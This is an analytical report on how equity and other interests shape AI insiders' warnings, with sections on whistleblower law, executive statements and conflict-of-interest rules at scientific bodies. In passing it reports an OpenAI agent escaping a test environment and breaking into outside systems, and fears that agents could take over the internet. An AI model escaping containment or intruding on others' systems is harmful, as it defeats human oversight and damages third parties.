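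Kwon reasonably describes a company's duties but does not say who decides whether to publish an unwelcome result. If Cunningham was right, the distortion did not depend on researchers owning shares. Even if economists with no equity reached honest conclusions, the public would see a favorable selection of them, as it does when a drug company does not publish a disappointing trial.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

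Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He complained that their safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

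Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. The company listed its shares about ten weeks after he left.

How much he gave up depends on whether one counts the whole grant or only the shares that would have vested soon. Suppose his grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years (both figures are invented). Staying two more months would have earned him $500,000. To get the other $3.5 million, he would have had to keep working at a company he considered reckless. Losing the shares is good evidence that he meant his resignation, but unlike Kokotajlo, he would have lost them by leaving even if he had said nothing afterwards.

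He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest. Trouble at Anthropic might help OpenAI, a competitor, while an industry-wide slowdown would probably make his shares less valuable. He accused both companies in the same post, which seems unlikely to raise the value of either.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His warning is therefore a prediction from incentives rather than testimony about misconduct, and outsiders can assess it almost as well as he can. He could better report what his colleagues thought. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he told Mills that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify continuing.

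Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed part of this account. He wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe, and put his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

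Hubinger's post is a strong counterexample to the idea that AI company employees cannot speak out. He kept his job when he wrote it, and as a senior employee of a company about to list its shares, he presumably had a lot of equity. Anthropic's leaders say themselves that AI in general is dangerous, so an employee can easily say it too. It is much more awkward to say that the company lacks a plan for the central problem, because that weakens the argument that a careful company should lead AI development.

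Equity may still have affected Hubinger. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay. An equity stake could influence that decision without changing the probability either of them would assign to the danger. Hubinger may also have stayed because he thinks alignment research is the best use of his time, and we can't tell from his post which reason mattered more.

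### The employee letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident.

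The number of signatories shows that equity does not silence everyone, but not how many people it does silence. The signatories came from more than one company, and even if all of them had worked for Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its present staff. Some of the people who did not sign will have disagreed with the letter, while others may have agreed and kept quiet.

Employees also had much less to lose by signing than by resigning. They did not have to give up unvested shares, and a large group gives its members some protection from retaliation. The policy would have applied to competitors too, as the biologists' pause on recombinant DNA did in 1974. One more signature was also unlikely to affect the share price.

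Comparing the letters of 2023 and 2026 is a poor test of whether equity affects conduct. More than 90 percent of employees signed within a day in 2023, when the demand served their financial interest, and a much smaller share of the workforce signed in 2026, when the demand might have cost them money. We would expect that difference if equity does affect conduct, but it could also arise because the first letter responded to an emergency at a single company, while the second asked for a long-term policy on which sincere people disagree.

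### Why resignations are a biased sample

People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of AI employees. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 think it is reckless. In one year, 40 of the 200 leave, and ten explain why in public. Another 80 people leave for ordinary reasons and say nothing about risk. The public then hears only warnings, although 800 of the staff don't think the company is reckless. If exit agreements silence nine of the ten critics, the public hears one warning instead of ten, even though opinion inside the company is the same.

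Journalists also filter which departures the public hears about. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills. An engineer who left the same week because she thought her company was too cautious would have attracted far less attention.

Wealth affects who can leave, and it can make people more or less free to speak. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably seen their stock vest. An engineer who has already sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose her job, while a recent hire with a mortgage may not. So the public may hear more from rich former employees, even if equity kept them quiet for years before they left.

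Many warnings also stay inside the company. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from employees about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who counted only resignations and public letters would have missed that these employees spoke up.

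Vesting dates offer a better test than individual stories. If shares first vest after six months, an employee in her fifth month has much more to lose by leaving than one in her seventh, though both have seen similar evidence. A cluster of resignations just after the date would show that equity delays departures. To find out whether it also delays warnings, a researcher would have to compare what people said before and after the date. Anthropic's staff can sell more of their shares once the company publishes its 2026 results, so a rise in criticism soon afterwards would suggest that some of them had been waiting to speak.

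### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no single federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Most existing laws protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, but many serious AI risks are legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 escape and told a government agency that the system was dangerous. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her.

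Financial law covers part of the gap. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees who report fraud at listed companies, and it added rewards after the 2008 financial crisis. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an employee could be protected if she reported that the company had misled investors about a model's safety. She would have much less protection if the company had described the danger accurately and released the model anyway.

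California's AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. They must reasonably believe that their company has violated SB 53 or that its work poses a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the law's coverage to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, even though they may be among the first to see a dangerous ability appear.

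The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers current and former employees and contractors, who would need only a reasonable belief that the problem they reported was real. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

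The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections, but its authors have since split it into 11 bills, and the package would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

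Even a strong law would leave some deterrents to speaking up, because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Colleagues who don't know which account is true may still decide that objecting is risky.

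Protection from retaliation also doesn't compensate an employee for a fall in the share price. If her disclosure makes the shares drop by 10 percent and she loses $4.4 million, nobody has retaliated against her, so she has no claim. The experiment by Rose and colleagues suggests that large rewards can overcome the reluctance that restricted stock creates, but Grassley's bill includes no rewards. The US program for securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in large cases, so a $30 million penalty would yield an award of $3 million to $9 million, roughly the size of her loss.

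Copying that program for AI would be difficult because penalties fund its rewards, and a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty. A fixed payment from public funds would avoid this problem, but it would give employees a financial stake in reporting danger, and someone would have to judge whether an ambiguous test result deserved the money.

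## Why do executives warn about their own products, and how much weight does a warning deserve?

Several chief executives of leading AI companies have said that the technology they sell could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 they asked governments to help slow it down. Employees who warn about AI can lose shares or their jobs, and these executives have far more to lose. If money simply made people play risk down, the executives would be the most reassuring people in the industry.

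### What the executives have said

Elon Musk has estimated the risk from AI at up to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Amodei's public position hardened during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power. But it also criticized "doomerism", by which Amodei meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and people who called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of better AI since about the summer, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including those of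 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, agreed the same day (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

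*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Under the plan, the government could block the training or release of a dangerous model, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Altman called the proposal "not a natural position for me",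 according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

None of these executives proposes to stop. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there was still no new law in early December.

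### Explanations that fit any answer

Self-interest could lead an executive to call AI dangerous, which advertises its power, or to call it safe, which protects sales. If self-interest would explain either statement equally well, it gives a listener no reason to disbelieve the one the executive made. Rejecting warnings because they serve the speaker's interests would also let people dismiss anyone who studies pandemics or nuclear war.

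An explanation becomes useful when some possible fact would count against it.

| Explanation of the warnings | What it would make surprising |
|---|---|
| Legal protection | Warnings that no law requires |
| Advertising to investors | Milder warnings to investors than to the public |
| Rules that burden small rivals | Support for rules that exempt small rivals |
| Attracting staff who care about safety | Stronger warnings as that group becomes less important to hiring |
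| Justifying the race | Willingness to stop if competitors stop too |
| Sincere belief | Dismissing the danger in private, or taking no costly precautions |

Executives may sincerely believe a warning and also benefit from it, and the benefit may have made the warning easier to believe.

### Legal protection

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose their risks when they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's list filled 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

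The length of Anthropic's risk section doesn't by itself show unusual fear. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section has about 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but that the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list also includes damage to Amodei's reputation.

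Adding a risk to the list does a company little harm, while leaving one out could expose it to shareholder lawsuits. Its lawyers would therefore probably mention extinction even if they thought it very unlikely. This legal incentive explains the filing well, but not Amodei's essays or Altman's posts, which no securities rule required.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns about existential risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. In that passage, the company reports a worry without saying how likely it thinks the disaster is. The blogger thezvi concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, its leaders sounded less alarmed to investors than to the public.

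### Advertising

A company that says its product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Evan Hubinger's post in support of Jacob Coxon as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before Anthropic's stock market listing.

The suspicion is most plausible when the danger is also the selling point. Amodei's main reason for slowing down is that AI has begun to improve AI. But thezvi reads the filing as making this process the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without AI that improves AI. Amodei's warning could therefore also persuade an investor to buy.

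Three facts fit the advertising explanation poorly. The filing, aimed at investors, seems to have been milder than the essays. The executives talk about their products' failures as well as their strength. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, and few customers want an agent that attacks the wrong target. Finally, in an interview released on the day he backed Amodei, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He may have had other reasons for the delay, but someone promoting shares would normally want people to be able to buy them.

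Amodei also repeated his warning 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the sale was over. The repeated warning is weaker evidence because the founders still hold most of their shares and benefit if the price rises.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. In debates about AI, people often use the term more loosely to mean that a company lobbies for rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

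David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, is the best-known person to make this charge. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot.

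Regulation can help a large company by burdening its smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with a law costs $20 million a year, whatever a company's size. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on compliance, and one with $50 million would spend 40 percent. The large company might gladly pay if the law kept the small one out of the market.

A law can avoid this by exempting small companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds would protect startups. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, has such thresholds. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by licensed outside organizations. The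 heaviest duties would therefore fall on the kind of company that Sacks suspects of wanting them. The commentary still raises the concern that there will be too few licensed assessors, so a growing company could run out of money while waiting for one. Capture could happen that way even if the bill's sponsors and supporters did not intend it.

A slowdown could also help a company against rivals of its own size. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, so he may have wanted to preserve its lead. But Musk and Hassabis backed him even though their companies were behind. They may have wanted time to catch up, but Zuckerberg's company was behind too, and he opposed the idea. Competitive self-interest rules out very little as an explanation if it can account for a leader who wants a slowdown, a follower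 who wants one and a follower who doesn't.

Sacks proposed a better test in September. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they set the pace of frontier AI development and needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they didn't slow down, he would conclude that they were seeking regulatory capture.

Both companies have since reported slowing down somewhat. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. I count these as a partial pass, since the delays were short and thezvi takes Anthropic's filing to mean that it won't go much further alone.

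Sacks also weakened his own test by arguing, in the same post, that slowing down would be good business because the companies could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. On his account, companies that slow down are avoiding lawsuits and companies that don't are seeking regulatory capture, so neither choice would persuade him that they are worried about anyone else.

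A different political motive fits the timing better. Berkowitz suggested in September that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Coxon's resignation had alarmed Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections then made safety laws more likely. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to propose rules it can accept. This could explain why Amodei and Altman offered detailed plans, but it explains their alarm less well, because someone hoping for mild rules would be unlikely to tell legislators that AI might take over the internet within a year.

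### Worried staff and worse rivals

Warnings can also help a company hire. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wants those companies to copy the practice, but his account also shows that a reputation for caution attracts talent. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan.

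By late 2026, executives may have needed to sound worried to keep their staff. VandeHei and Allen relay reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. This explanation assumes that the staff are sincerely worried. Their worry is some evidence of danger because they know the models, but companies that hire people for their concern about safety would have worried employees even if the danger were small.

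The warnings became stronger as Anthropic hired thousands of people from outside the safety community and prominent figures in that community turned against the company. If recruitment were the main motive, the warnings should have softened.

A warning can also justify continuing to build. Anthropic has long held that a company can lead on safety only by building advanced models itself, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Amodei now adds that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments might get powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would therefore slow down only as far as the US lead over China allows, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

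Amodei's argument would be more suspicious if he blamed the danger entirely on others, but he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the July incident had happened to it. The best test would be an enforceable agreement under which competitors, including those in China, also stopped. A builder who continued only because of them would then have no reason to continue. Amodei has other reasons, such as curing diseases, so even if he refused to stop, that would not prove that his argument about rivals was a pretext. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders can't hold him to this unless he names the evidence that would convince him.

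### Sincere belief

Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, so his concern predates his fortune. He also has not always favored the most alarming position. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

His change of mind is more informative than his worry. He ran an AI company in both 2023 and 2026, so the motives that come with that job cannot explain why he said something new. He gave specific reasons, and outsiders can check at least one of them, the July incident. But some of his incentives changed at the same time, because a stock market listing was approaching and the public had become alarmed.

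Internal messages could show whether executives believe their own warnings, much as internal documents did for the tobacco companies. They might show an AI company's leaders laughing at the dangers they describe in public. But many of the employees reporters have talked to so far seem at least as worried as their bosses, which suggests the warnings are sincere.

People can really fear a catastrophe and still build AI if they think that stopping would not make a catastrophe less likely. Amodei thinks this, though critics often argue that anyone with that fear would stop. He may be wrong about the effect of stopping, and his stake in Anthropic gives him a reason to make that mistake, but he could still be sincere.

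### How far a warning should move a listener

How much weight an executive's warning deserves depends on how much more often someone in that position would give it if the risk were high than if it were low. Listeners don't need to settle the executive's motives to decide this. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator's approval of a model.

Suppose insiders call the risk low 95 percent of the time when it is low, and 80 percent of the time when it is high. They warn the rest of the time. A listener who starts out thinking that high and low risk are equally likely can picture 100 cases of each. The listener will hear 175 reassurances, and the risk will be low in 95 of those cases, or 54 percent, so a reassurance should barely change the listener's estimate. There will be only 25 warnings, but the risk will be high in 20 of those cases, or 80 percent.

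People trust a statement against interest because the speaker stands to lose if others believe it. This reasoning fails if warnings also benefit the speaker. Suppose insiders warn in 50 of 100 low-risk cases and 60 of 100 high-risk cases. The risk is high in 60 of the 110 cases with a warning, so a warning raises the probability of high risk only from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

| Situation | Warnings when risk is low | Warnings when risk is high | Chance of high risk after a warning | Chance of low risk without a warning |
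|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings are costly | 5% | 20% | 80% | 54% |
| Warnings also pay | 50% | 60% | 55% | 56% |
| Lawyers want a warning | 90% | 99% | 52% | 91% |

The last row uses invented figures for a stock market filing. A warning in such a filing is very weak evidence of danger, but a missing one would be strong evidence that the company's lawyers saw no danger worth mentioning.

The listener's initial estimate also matters. Someone who first put the chance of high risk at 10 percent would raise it to 31 percent after a warning that goes against the speaker's interests, but only to 12 percent after one that serves them.

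Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the speakers reached their views separately. If four executives independently give a warning that benefits them, a listener who thought the claim 50 percent likely to be true could raise that estimate to 67 percent. If three of them were following the first, the estimate should rise only to 55 percent, as it would after a single warning. The four who spoke on September 12 did so within nine hours, partly in reply to one another, after the same incident and under the same political pressure. Their warnings should count for more than one independent warning, but far less than four.

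An executive's statement usually contains several claims that deserve different weights. Heads of AI companies now commonly say that AI in general is dangerous, so that claim probably belongs near the second row of the table. An admission that the executive's own company has had similar incidents is closer to the first row, and so is support for a government power to block the company's own models. Amodei also claims that his company's record vindicates its strategy, which almost any chief executive would say in any circumstances. By the same reasoning, a warning from Zuckerberg would be more informative than another from Amodei, because Zuckerberg has so far resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

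The percentages are guesses, and people who distrust an executive will guess differently from people who admire him. Writing them down still helps people see where they disagree. Someone who says a warning is worthless must argue that the executive would have been just as likely to give it if the danger were small.

### Safety organizations and skeptics

Organizations that campaign about AI risk depend on donors and public attention, and they would lose much of their purpose if the danger turned out to be small. Many of their staff could find well-paid work elsewhere, so status and a sense of mission are probably stronger motives than job security. Suppose such an organization warns 90 percent of the time when a risk is high and 70 percent of the time when it is low, and otherwise says the risk is small. A listener who starts at even odds should become 56 percent confident that the risk is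 high after a warning, but 75 percent confident that it is low after hearing that it is small. A safety group's statement that a model is less dangerous than it had feared therefore deserves more weight than one of its warnings.

Townhall objects that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, also directs money to groups that want AI regulated. If his investment determined those groups' positions, they should favor rules that suit Anthropic. But some AI safety experts say that Amodei's November plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which would presumably also lower the value of Anthropic's shares.

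Skeptics also have stakes. Venture capitalists like Sacks make money when young technology companies grow, and many expect regulation to slow that growth. In 2025 Sacks described his government job as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington, and complained that fear could kill new technologies "in the cradle", according to FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*. We would expect him to oppose new rules whether or not AI was dangerous, so his opposition is weak evidence about the danger, while a call from him for a mandatory pause would be strong evidence.

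Anyone can check his argument about fixed costs without taking his word for it. They can read a bill's thresholds, estimate the cost of an audit and work out which companies would struggle to pay for it.

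## How do scientific and regulatory bodies handle conflicts of interest, and does it work?

Expert bodies that assess drugs, chemicals and food have long depended on scientists with a stake in the outcome. They make these experts declare their interests, keep them out of particular decisions, or bar them from panels. They also try to balance opposing views and to separate the people who assess a product from those who promote it. Researchers have tested disclosure in experiments and studied votes on drug committees, but they know much less about whether the other measures improve judgments.

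### Disclosure

Expert bodies differ on who they disclose conflicts of interest to. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food, additives and pesticides for the European Union, publishes its experts' declarations. Under the rules in EFSA (2025), experts must list their jobs, investments, consulting, research funding and patents from the past five years, and report any change within 45 days. Twice a year EFSA checks a random sample of these declarations and may ask to see tax returns. If an expert hid a conflict, EFSA can ban her for up to ten years, and must then review the scientific work she contributed to.

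The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, keeps its conflict-of-interest disclosure forms confidential. It destroys each person's form five years after the end of the assessment they worked on (IPCC, *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form*, 2024). Outsiders therefore have to trust the committee that reads the forms. In March 2013, this committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's leading bodies and found no conflict of interest, although some committee members had worried at an earlier meeting about how little the forms contained (IPCC, 2018).

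Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only if the audience knows how much to discount the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a few feet away. Each student got advice from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. The experimenters told only some students that their adviser gained from a high guess.

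| How the adviser earned money | Average recommendation | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure raised the recommendations by about $4. The guessers became more skeptical, but not enough to cancel the increase, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the skepticism they expected, or they may have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned.

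Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened if someone else disclosed the conflict or if people could decide in private. A panel could apply both remedies by having staff announce members' interests and voting by secret ballot.

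Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure reduces bias. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it tended to turn it down, and their advice became less biased. Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias among advisers whose profession has a strong norm of putting clients first, apparently because it reminded them of the norm. These results suggest that disclosure does most good before someone acquires an interest, for example while a professor is still deciding whether to buy AI shares. An employee under a lock-up can't respond to a disclosure rule by selling the shares she already has.

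Experts don't reliably adjust for conflicts of interest when they read research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 physicians summaries of invented drug trials that differed in their methods and funding. The physicians were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial, but they discounted rigorous trials about as much as weak ones, and so discounted good evidence too heavily. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which they randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' conflicts of interest. Seeing them made no measurable difference to the reviewers' ratings.

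### Recusal and waivers

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on it for its advisory committees, which vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug, though the FDA makes the final decision. US law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child.

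*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the FDA handles conflicts of interest among committee members. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their investments, contracts, grants and relationships. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can recuse the member or seek a waiver. A waiver requires them to conclude either that the committee's need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or that the interest is too small to affect the member's work. The FDA must publish the waiver and the reasons for it at least 15 days before the meeting.

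The auditors looked at 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations, and members withdrew or had to withdraw 15 times, or 3 percent. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member who held $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the drug's maker. It noted that these shares made up less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate. Most employees of a frontier AI company would probably be well above 5 percent, since their company shares are likely to be most of what they own.

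The public can see who received a waiver but not how the FDA decides whether someone has a conflict. The agency withdrew its published ten-step procedure for this in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. On seven occasions, it also let members take part even though an outsider might have questioned their impartiality, for example because of a close relationship with someone involved. Ethics rules generally prevent the agency from disclosing those decisions.

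The best evidence on how conflicts affect these committees comes from their votes. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members without ties. If members without ties favored the company half the time, members tied only to it would do so about 60 percent of the time. Members who served on an advisory board for that company and no competitor had almost five times the odds of members without ties, which corresponds to 83 percent under the same assumption.

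Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their interests may cancel out, because approval helps one client and hurts another, or experts who work for many companies may not depend on any one of them. Selection could also explain part of the overall pattern, since a company would naturally invite scientists who already like its drug onto its advisory board. Pham-Kanter did not observe how members would have voted without their ties.

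Her finding doesn't rule out bias from owning shares in several AI companies. The incentives might cancel out when an expert compares one company's model with another's. But if the expert has to judge whether AI as a whole needs strict regulation, a worrying conclusion could lower the value of all the shares at once.

A biased member also rarely decides a vote. If a tie to the company raises the chance of a favorable vote from 50 to 60 percent, one such member adds a tenth of a vote on average. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied an overlapping set of FDA meetings and found that excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any meeting. But they could only remove the conflicted members' own votes, so if one of those members had persuaded colleagues during the discussion, the colleagues' votes would still have counted.

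### Exclusion above a threshold

Many bodies act on an interest before any particular decision comes up, and most of these bodies ignore small interests. In 2012 the US Public Health Service, which funds most federal medical research, began requiring researchers to tell their universities about interests of more than $5,000 in a listed company, down from $10,000. The new threshold applies to the combined value of a researcher's shares and a year's payments from the company. The mean Anthropic employee's $44 million is 8,800 times that threshold. The university decides whether an interest above the threshold is a conflict and what to do about it, so having one doesn't automatically disqualify a researcher.

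The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, engineering and medicine, go further. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars people from any committee that draws conclusions if its work could directly and predictably affect their finances, or if it could affect a company they work for. Shares worth less than $15,000 don't count, and the Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, still uses that figure. The Academies can make an exception only if they can't find someone available who has the necessary expertise and no conflict, and they must then publish the conflict.

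The European Food Safety Authority's 2024 independence policy bars people from its scientific panels if they have investments, "irrespective of their magnitude", in a company affected by the agency's work. Funds that the expert doesn't control are exempt. The policy also bars current employees of such companies, campaign groups and other lobbying organizations.

A threshold treats everyone above it alike, so a scientist with $16,000 of shares and one with $44 million both fail the Academies' test. A total ban avoids arguments about where to set the threshold, but it excludes people whose interest is too small to matter. If a decision would move a company's shares by 10 percent, someone with $1,000 of them would gain or lose $100, which probably matters less to her than being right.

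The bodies also differ on interests that have ended. The Academies allow a scientist who has just left a company to join a committee if she discloses the job and has kept no disqualifying interest. EFSA would make her wait two years if the job concerned the panel's subject. It applies the same wait to consultants and to researchers who received more than a quarter of their relevant funding from private companies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a US watchdog group, complained that the Academies' new policy still did not keep people with potentially problematic interests off committees.

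A waiting period deals with money better than with habits of thought. In the court experiment by Engel and Glockner, people's predictions still favored their old side after they gave up the role. Nobody knows how long this effect lasts in someone who held a role for years, so there is little evidence for choosing two years over one or five.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. Everyone who takes part in its evaluations must be free of conflicts. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) recommended that members of an evaluation group also refuse related paid work, such as testifying as an expert witness, until IARC publishes the evaluation. This prevents scientists from profiting immediately from an evaluation they helped to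 write. IARC also posts the names of likely members about two months before a meeting, so that outsiders can point out interests those members failed to disclose.

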